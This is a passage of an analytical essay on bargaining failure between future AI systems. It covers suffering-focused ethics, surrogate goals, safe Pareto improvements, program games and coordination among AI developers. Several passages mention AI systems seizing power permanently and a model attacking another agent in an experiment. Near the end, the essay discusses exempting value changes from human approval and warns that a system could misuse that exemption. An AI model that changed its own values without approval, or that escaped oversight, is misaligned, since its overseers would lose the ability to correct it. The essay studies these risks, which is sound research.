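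More troublingly, a failed bargain could start to look desirable. This never happens in the original example, because the expected loss from failure keeps growing with *k*. But suppose again that extinction has a 9.9% chance and the conflict with executed threats only 0.1%. Then someone with a *k* above about 200 would prefer these risks to a certain settlement. With the example's amounts of suffering, failure increases expected suffering only if the conflict is more than one forty-ninth as likely as extinction. The case for preventing bargaining failure purely to reduce suffering therefore depends on there being a real danger of vast suffering for those who survive a failed bargain.

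Even someone who accepted all these numbers would have strong reasons not to try to make extinction more likely. She could be wrong about the numbers or about morality, and extinction is irreversible. Most other people want humanity to survive, and Althaus and Gloor urge people who prioritise preventing suffering not to fight efforts to ensure this. DiGiovanni warns against trying to minimise suffering by whatever means seem best, because people with flawed models of the world can easily do more harm than good.

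#### The chance to correct a moral mistake

MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty is a reason to put survival first, because our descendants could then think carefully about what matters and change course. Suppose we think the right value of *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 300. The settlement is then worth either 99 or −200, for an average of −50.5, and extinction looks better. But if our descendants would discover the right value, and would peacefully end their civilisation if it were 300, the average would be 49.5. Survival is better than extinction if the chance that they would discover the right value and act on it is above about 50%.

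DiGiovanni replies that the futures with the most suffering are often ones in which nobody can change course. If people settle distant parts of space before they have thought through their values, the distances may prevent them from coordinating later. AI systems that took power permanently would also deprive people of the choice. This reply is especially convincing for failed bargains, because if a system has bound itself to carry out its threats, the survivors can't stop it by becoming wiser. Wanting to preserve our options is therefore a reason to prevent both kinds of failure, not only the kind that kills everyone.

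#### What moral uncertainty recommends

Uncertainty can also lead someone who isn't suffering-focused to take s-risks seriously. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that classical utilitarianism is right and *k* is 1, and a 20% chance that *k* is 100. If she averages the two values, weighted by probability, she should act as if *k* were 20.8. Executed threats then make up about 61% of the expected loss from failure.

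This method lets a view with very high stakes dominate even when she finds it implausible. It also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on both views. Althaus and Gloor mention an alternative, a "moral parliament" in which each view gets votes according to how plausible it is. The view with a *k* of 100 would get a fifth of the votes, which might mean a fifth of the budget for s-risks. That is a more modest share, but still far more than s-risks would get if she followed only the view she thinks most likely.

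#### Working with people who disagree

People with different values can waste a lot of effort working against each other. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying against space exploration because it could spread suffering, while another lobbies for it because it could create a great civilisation. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to spend their money on something they agree about.

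They could also make a deal. Suppose those who want a large future accept safeguards that reduce the settlement's happiness from 100 to 95 and its suffering from 1 to 0.1. A classical utilitarian would value the settlement at 94.9 instead of 99. Someone with a *k* of 300 would value it at 65 instead of −200, so she would prefer it to extinction and have reason to help bring it about. If her group's help raised the chance of reaching a settlement from 90% to 94%, with extinction as the only alternative, the classical utilitarian would gain too. Forethought expects such moral trades to offer enormous gains in many cases, but they are likely to be smaller when both groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes.

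### Knutsson's argument from the ethics of risk

All these calculations assume we can add up happiness and suffering across different beings. Knutsson argues for giving severe suffering priority without this assumption, by asking when it is acceptable to expose others to risk. He thinks exposing others to risk always needs justification, and that it is harder to justify when the possible harm is extreme, when the people exposed have not consented, and when somebody else would benefit.

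Knutsson adds that a risk is especially hard to justify when it brings only a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. Suppose a driver speeds to hospital, slightly endangering pedestrians, to save an injured passenger from chronic pain. This seems right, but driving the same way just to intensify a passenger's pleasure seems wrong. Knutsson denies that a greater benefit to others is enough to justify exposing someone to a risk of extreme harm, so the difference is not simply that the injured passenger gains more.

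Knutsson applies this to attempts to fill the future with happy beings. If such an attempt goes badly, the victims will probably not be the individuals who would have been happy if it had gone well, because the two futures would be so different. The victims would therefore have borne the risk without any chance of the benefit. He also denies that a lack of happy beings is a disaster, and sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet.

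He counts the deaths and suffering that extinction would involve as he would in any other disaster, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them. But he doesn't count the end of the species as a further loss. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it.

The beings who would suffer if someone carried out a threat have no say in the negotiations and nothing to gain from the full settlement. On Knutsson's principles, putting them at risk by holding out for more than the safe deal seems wrong even to a negotiator who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, if the extra gains are pure benefits. The objection is weaker if those gains would prevent suffering elsewhere.

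The argument may rule out too much. Parents expose every child to some risk of a terrible life, and the child can't consent. If a happy life is only a pure benefit to the child, having children also looks hard to justify. Knutsson can answer that the principle is a matter of degree, and that the risk to an ordinary child is far smaller than the risks he has in mind. But then we have to decide how much risk is too much, which brings back some of the weighing he hoped to avoid.

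It is also unclear whether people who prevent extinction impose a risk on anyone. A diplomat who stops a nuclear war saves people who are already alive. If some of their distant descendants create vast suffering, most of us would blame the descendants. Knutsson replies that keeping humanity going makes the later harm possible, and that it can be selfish to secure our own survival at the expense of future victims. His objection is serious when we can foresee the harm, but much less so when we have no idea whether saving people now will make the distant future better or worse.

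Knutsson accepts that the main objection to working on s-risks is that the effort could go to people who need help now. He suggests doing both by helping the victims of wars of aggression or revenge in ways that also strengthen their defences, which might discourage such wars in future. Helping one side could also prolong a war, so whether this reduced suffering would depend on the case.

### Where the views agree

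In the invented example, everyone who gives suffering at least as much weight as happiness, or gives it lexical priority, ranks the conflict in which threats are carried out last. They disagree about how a settlement compares with extinction, but none of them would choose a measure whose only effect was to turn a war that killed everyone into that conflict.

People who value happy lives, people who want to prevent deaths and people who care most about suffering could all support measures that make every kind of bargaining failure less likely, though for different reasons. If better negotiation cut both risks by a fifth, it would be worth about 2.1 to a classical utilitarian, 2.8 to someone with a *k* of 10 and 10 to someone with a *k* of 100. Knutsson rejects this way of calculating, but he considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks and thinks preventing the most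 dangerous conflicts is good from several moral perspectives.

Classical utilitarians and people who put suffering first agree less than they seem to, because they would give up different amounts for peace. A classical utilitarian might refuse a deal that closed off half of space, while someone with a *k* of 60 would accept it to avoid a 1% risk of the worst outcome. They might also disagree about which part of the problem to fund next. If one project prevented wars that would kill everyone and another only made threats less likely to be carried out, a donor's choice would depend on how likely each danger was and how much weight the donor gave to suffering.

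## Measures that prevent failed bargains or limit the harm

To reduce the danger, people can try to make agreement more likely, for example with inspections, mediators or a rule of fairness that both sides accept in advance. They can also try to ensure that rivals who still can't agree do less harm to each other and to bystanders.

Making failed bargains less harmful appeals especially to people who focus on suffering. In the invented example with a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of executed threats, cutting both risks by a fifth was worth 2.1 to a classical utilitarian and 10 to someone who weighs suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness. A project that left both risks unchanged but prevented half of the executed threats from causing any suffering would be worth only 0.25 to the classical utilitarian, but 25 to the other person. Making failure less harmful can also help when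 rivals have irreconcilable ideas of fairness, because it doesn't require them to agree.

Softening failure has a drawback, because people take more risks when failure hurts less. In the earlier game of Chicken, where a crash is worth −9, a driver dares only if she is more than 83% sure that the other will swerve. If padded bumpers raised the value of a crash to −2 and changed nothing else, she would dare whenever she was more than 60% sure. Crashes would be milder but more frequent. The most interesting proposals try to soften failure without giving anyone a reason to bargain harder.

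### A harmless target for threats

In the earlier example of a threat, A demands 20 square kilometres of B's land and commits to causing vast suffering if B refuses. B considers that suffering as bad as losing 100 square kilometres, and causing it would be as bad for A as losing 5. If B has a one in four chance of giving in, A expects to gain the equivalent of 1.25 square kilometres and B expects to lose the equivalent of 80.

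Suppose B hands its negotiations to an AI system and gives the system a surrogate goal, an idea that Clifton credits to Baumann. The system keeps all of B's goals and gains one more, which is to prevent a certain pattern of lamps in an empty desert. It ranks that pattern as slightly worse than the suffering. A can now threaten to light the lamps. If A would also lose 5 by carrying out this threat, and B's system still gives in about a quarter of the time, A does at least as well as before and has no reason to threaten suffering instead. When B's system refuses, A lights some lamps and nobody suffers. By B's original values, the expected loss drops from 80 to 5, and the remaining 5 comes from the land the system sometimes gives up.

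This works only if A finds the new threat at least as attractive as the old one. If A lost 8 by lighting the lamps, threatening to light them would lose A 1 on average, and A would go back to threatening to cause suffering. If A lost only 1 by lighting them, it would gain 4.25 from the threat, so B could expect more threats and would lose more land. A spiteful A, which wants the suffering for its own sake, would have no interest in lighting lamps, however little it lost by doing so.

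B's system must also take the lamps as seriously as it takes the suffering, and A must be able to check that it does. B will be tempted to tell the system to refuse every time, because B knows that the lamps are harmless. But if A expects the system to give in to this threat only 15% of the time, A loses 1.25 by threatening the lamps and still gains 1.25 by threatening suffering. The system could also care too much about the lamps. If it gave in 40% of the time, A's gain would rise to 5 and B's expected loss of land to 8.

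The Center on Long-Term Risk says surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A system that already hates the lamps has something to lose when it decides how much to demand from A. If B fixed those demands itself, it could demand recklessly, because it would know that only its successor would ever care about the lamps.

### Improving a game without predicting it

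Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a general version of this idea in 2022. A change to a game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if every player is certain to do at least as well as they would have in the original game, however it would have gone, and at least one player might do better. They studied players who let representatives play for them and can agree to give those representatives different goals. The certainty depends on some assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another, but it doesn't require anyone to predict how either game will go.

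Giving a representative new goals convinces a rival only if the rival can see how the representative makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for commitments that outsiders could check just by watching what the players do. One of their solutions is a token game, in which the players write moves on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the players have promised beforehand what they will do in the real game after each combination of moves.

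*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. Its example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver has an extra option, to concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, whatever the first driver does. Without payments, the second driver would never concede, because swerving always gets him more. But conceding gives the drivers a total of 8, and no other outcome gives them more than 6. If the first driver can pay the second, they can share the difference.

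| What the drivers write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Only the first writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays him 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays him 5 |
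| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays him 4 |

Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, halfway between *v* and 5, and nobody is worse off in any row. If *p* is the chance that the other driver writes "swerve", writing "dare" is worth 7*p* − 2 and writing "swerve" is worth *p* + 3. A driver should therefore dare when *p* is above 5/6, as in the original game. The padded bumpers made daring more tempting because they improved only the crash. The token game also raises the reward for giving way, from 1 to 3, which cancels that temptation.

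The token game can succeed where an ordinary compromise fails. Suppose each driver is 95% sure that the other will swerve. Each then expects 4.3 from daring in the original game. That adds up to 8.6, but no deal can give them more than 8 in total, so at least one of them will reject any fixed settlement. Each expects 4.65 from the token game, however, so both should agree to play it. Both then write "dare", just as they would have dared in the original game, and each gets −2 instead of −9.

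A crash is still possible, because mutual daring has to stay bad enough to deter the drivers. The same is true in the 2025 paper's example, where two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. A token game without payments raises each side's payoff from a naval clash from −10 to −5.5, but still leaves a five-in-eight chance of war, which would otherwise be certain.

Another scheme in the 2026 paper replaces the crash with a loss of money. Before they play, the drivers sell an outsider the right to a payment that depends on what they write. They always carry out the outcome with the largest total, then make payments that leave each driver with what the original game would have given. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, the outsider receives 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. An outsider who thinks each driver has a one-in-six chance of writing "dare" values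 this right at 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers keep the sale price whatever they write.

This is much better for bystanders, but it is hard to imagine between great powers. Each side would have to owe a sum that hurt it as much as the war would have, and then pay it. The buyer would also have to be outside the dispute, and there may be no such party if the war would have endangered everyone.

### How often such improvements exist

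Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how widely these methods apply. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1, and calculated whether each game had an SPI. The average gains in the table are increases in the two players' combined payoff, assuming that every outcome is equally likely once the players have ruled out their clearly inferior options.

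| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agreeing on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Giving representatives different goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game in which players can also destroy some of their own gains | 10.6% | 0.049 |
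| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Payments make a very large difference to token games, but the 46.3% is less impressive than it looks, because in 33% of all the games only one player could gain from the token game. The other would neither gain nor lose by agreeing, and might well demand a share. Both players could gain in only about 13% of the games.

Random games are also a poor sample of real disputes. War between well-armed rivals leaves much more room for improvement than a typical random game, which is encouraging. But players in these games can transfer unlimited amounts to each other without any loss, while two AI systems with very different goals may have little to offer each other.

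### Agents that read each other's programs

If AI systems could inspect each other's code, they could make promises that depend on what they found there. For instance, a program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, which makes cooperation stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Such promises don't settle disputes in which each side wants a different agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

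Each assistant may submit a program that always demands its own principal's favourite, expecting the other to give way. If both do this, the meeting doesn't happen, even though each could read the other's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a second stage. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful, each lists the better outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their original instructions.

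The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, each player loses nothing by making its list long enough to guarantee both players a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this is 1 for each. The first assistant can safely accept any outcome that gives the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. This offers the other side no more than it would have got by giving way, so the other side has no reason to shorten its own list. The second assistant does the same, so slot 3 is on both lists and the assistants settle on it instead of failing to agree.

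For powerful actors, this guarantee protects against disaster but does little else. In the territorial dispute where war is worth −100 to each country, the efficient divisions run from 100–0 to 0–100, so the guaranteed minimum is 0 for each. The countries might leave the whole territory empty, which wastes all of it but avoids the war. In the milder dispute, where each country expects 30 from war, the guarantee adds nothing, because 30 is already above the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that they can't guarantee more, because players with different favourites could always get stuck at the minimum. The minimum is a poor result for someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people, but it avoids most of what someone focused on suffering fears from such a war.

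The proof assumes that the players submit their programs at the same time, can read each other's code exactly and know each other's payoffs. It also assumes that they don't expect anyone to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. If the lists contain several good outcomes, the rule for choosing among them must never give either player a worse result when options both prefer are added. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still hold if the players move at different times, but its researchers still need to check this.

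#### Bargaining harder because there is a safety net

The Center also thinks the renegotiation program needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages exploitation. Once both assistants know that a clash will lead to slot 3, insisting on a favourite slot gives an assistant a payoff of 3 if the other gives way and 1 if it doesn't. Giving way never gives it more than 1. Cautious assistants that would have given way now have a reason to insist, so two of them can end up with 1 each when one of them would otherwise have had 3.

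Simulated conflict has the same weakness. Rivals who use it make their usual demands, but if bargaining fails, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the first territorial example, suppose A and B can each demand either 40 or 60. If simulating the war means that A gets 50 from a clash instead of 30, A does better by demanding 60, whatever B demands.

The natural remedy is to offer the safety net only to a rival that doesn't raise its demands in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, an agent makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that its rival wouldn't join.

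An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose it demands 60% from every rival because it expects most of them to join the scheme, but would have demanded 50% from one rival if it had known that rival wouldn't join. That rival stays out and asks for 50%, and they fight a real war that they would have avoided without the scheme. This seems a good reason to want foreknowledge independence too, although that condition is harder to verify. The Center hasn't yet settled whether it is necessary.

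### Where the improvements could fail

The case for token games depends on people playing strategically identical games in the same way. Many people don't do this, and neither do today's AI systems. In the survival experiment described earlier, GPT-4o attacked the other agent much less often when the prompt called the situation a game. If writing "dare" on paper feels less serious than driving at someone, two drivers who would both have swerved may both write "dare". They would then get −2 each instead of 3, so the token game would not be a safe improvement. Advanced systems may be more consistent, but someone would have to test this on the systems that will do the bargaining.

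The players must also believe each other's commitments. The token games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* make this easier because anyone can see afterwards whether the players kept their word, and courts or damaged reputations can punish those who didn't. But no court can enforce a treaty between nuclear powers. After both drivers in the example write "dare", they may have to go through with a crash that neither wants any more. If each expects the other to call it off, writing "dare" is no longer dangerous, and the token game no longer resembles the original.

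Even rivals who trust each other completely have to agree on which improvement to use. In Chicken with the option to concede, another token game would in every outcome give the first driver 2 more than she would otherwise have had and leave the second driver's payoffs unchanged. A mirror-image game would do the same for the second driver. A driver who is 95% sure that the other will swerve expects to gain only 0.35 from the even-handed token game but 2 from the one that favours her. If both drivers are this confident, each has a reason to hold out for the game that favours them.

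This repeats the original dispute with less at stake, because if the players fail to agree, the worst result is that they play the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments make this problem harder, since money that helps one player comes from the other. The minimum that DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee partly solves the problem, but only for agents that meet their assumptions.

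People who focus on suffering have a further reason for caution, because a Pareto improvement is defined only by the players' gains and losses. In the token game that favours the first driver, mutual daring would lead to a real crash with a probability of 11/12 instead of 5/12. Both versions are safe for the drivers, but they are not equally safe for pedestrians. Two AI systems could likewise choose an improvement that saves them resources but does almost nothing for the beings they would hurt. Protecting third parties therefore requires checking how each outcome affects them, as well as whether the bargainers are better off.

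### Better promises and more dangerous threats

Many of these measures depend on credible commitments, and technology that makes commitments credible can also make threats credible. In the earlier example, B could safely ignore A's threat if A had no way to bind itself and no reputation to protect.

If targets always believed threats, each threat might be less likely to fail, but threateners would make more of them. Suppose more credible commitments by A raise B's chance of giving in from 25% to 90%, and A responds by making ten threats instead of one. The expected number of threats A carries out rises from 0.75 to 1, and B gives up far more land.

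Disclosure can backfire in a similar way. Suppose B gives in to threats a quarter of the time if it cares about distant suffering, and never if it doesn't. If A thinks there is an even chance that B cares, A expects to lose about 1.9 by making the threat, so it leaves B alone. If B then lets A read its code as part of a peace agreement, and A learns that B does care, A expects to gain 1.25 by making the threat. An honest altruist may be safer if rivals can inspect its military strength but not its values.

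Clifton points out that transparency can make commitment races either safer or more dangerous. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device works. But openness also gives rivals more reason to commit, as the example of the blindfolded driver showed. He asks what mix of openness and secrecy would be safest. The answer depends on when monitoring reveals a commitment. Monitoring helps most if there is still time to stop the commitment, and least if it only proves that the commitment is final.

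Courts enforce contracts, and this seems to have made trade much easier. But as Clifton notes, the law doesn't usually let someone ask to be locked up if he fails to carry out a threat. Developers could try to copy this distinction by building tools that can bind AI systems to treaties but not to extortion. A tool that any system could use for any purpose would be more dangerous. The line isn't always clear, though, because a promise to punish anyone who breaks a treaty is itself a threat.

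### Agreements between AI developers

Developers could act before their systems meet. Torges thinks developers may be better placed to agree than the systems they build, because they know less about whom an agreement will favour. They can't easily predict whether the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution would win their successors more of the resources of space, but they can see that a war would be terrible. People also tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the largest share, and AI systems may not have this helpful bias.

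Developers could try to make their separate systems compatible by agreeing on similar training environments and rewards, on common instructions for the people who rate a system's behaviour, or on a procedure for high-stakes negotiations. They probably couldn't choose a system's bargaining principles directly, because today's training methods leave such principles implicit in what the system has learned. They could also let their systems play against one another before release. Torges notes that requiring each new system to pass tests against existing ones would make later developers adapt to the first, but would also give all developers a reason to rush to be first.

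The other option is to build one joint system, which removes bargaining between systems. Torges tentatively considers this better from an altruistic point of view, especially in a close race, and thinks developers would find it harder to back out. But the developers would have to negotiate what the system should value and how to divide its ownership, and then make two organisations work as one. An agreement on compatibility largely enforces itself, because a developer that breaks it risks a ruinous conflict for its own system too. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged or built a single system just to solve a coordination problem. Countries have collaborated on projects such as CERN and the International Space Station, but mostly to share costs and expertise.

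His preference for a joint system looks weaker if we also consider suffering that doesn't come from conflict. A single system controlled by a cruel ruler, or with a slightly wrong idea of happiness, would have no rival to stop it. Compatible systems might still go to war, but they could also restrain one another to some extent. Which is safer depends on whether failed bargains or bad values are the greater danger, and nobody has good estimates of either.

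Developers who want compatibility may still fail to achieve it. If one of them is clearly ahead and makes its choice public, the others do best to follow. In a close race, each may commit to its own design before seeing the others'. Affonso's experiments suggest that developers would also have to recheck compatibility after each release, and competition law may limit what companies can coordinate.

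### Research under way in 2026

In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk divided its research between experiments on the personas of language models and conceptual work on SPIs. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a broader interest in how AI systems interact, including the topics covered in the report by Hammond and colleagues and the problem of tournaments that reward spite.

In its agenda for SPIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk says AI systems will probably use them without outside help, since everyone gains. It worries that the systems or their developers might first rule out SPIs, for example by making a crude commitment in haste. It therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether giving them material about SPIs improves their advice. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about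 SPIs, even with a lot of context. They also want to learn which questions they can delegate to AI assistants as the models improve.

The tests could also lead to mistakes. The Center worries that attempts to stop models from ruling out SPIs might also delay commitments that would support them. This is partly why it focuses on narrow, clear-cut failures rather than on how models bargain in general. By late 2026 it had also published an analysis of reasons an agent might refuse an SPI, including higher demands, fear of looking aggressive and disagreement about which SPI to choose.

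The Center hopes to persuade AI companies to keep the option of SPIs open. The April agenda describes a "pitch", which its researchers had yet to write, for the technical staff who decide how to train and deploy models. The Center wants to ask for precautions that take little effort rather than major changes to training. In one example, a developer forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

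The Center thinks this exception would add very little risk, which seems too optimistic. A system with bad values could misuse the exception by describing some other change as a surrogate goal, or by wrongly deciding that nobody was available to ask. Developers could avoid this by choosing and testing a surrogate goal themselves before releasing the system, but they would have to do this work while they had other reasons to hurry.
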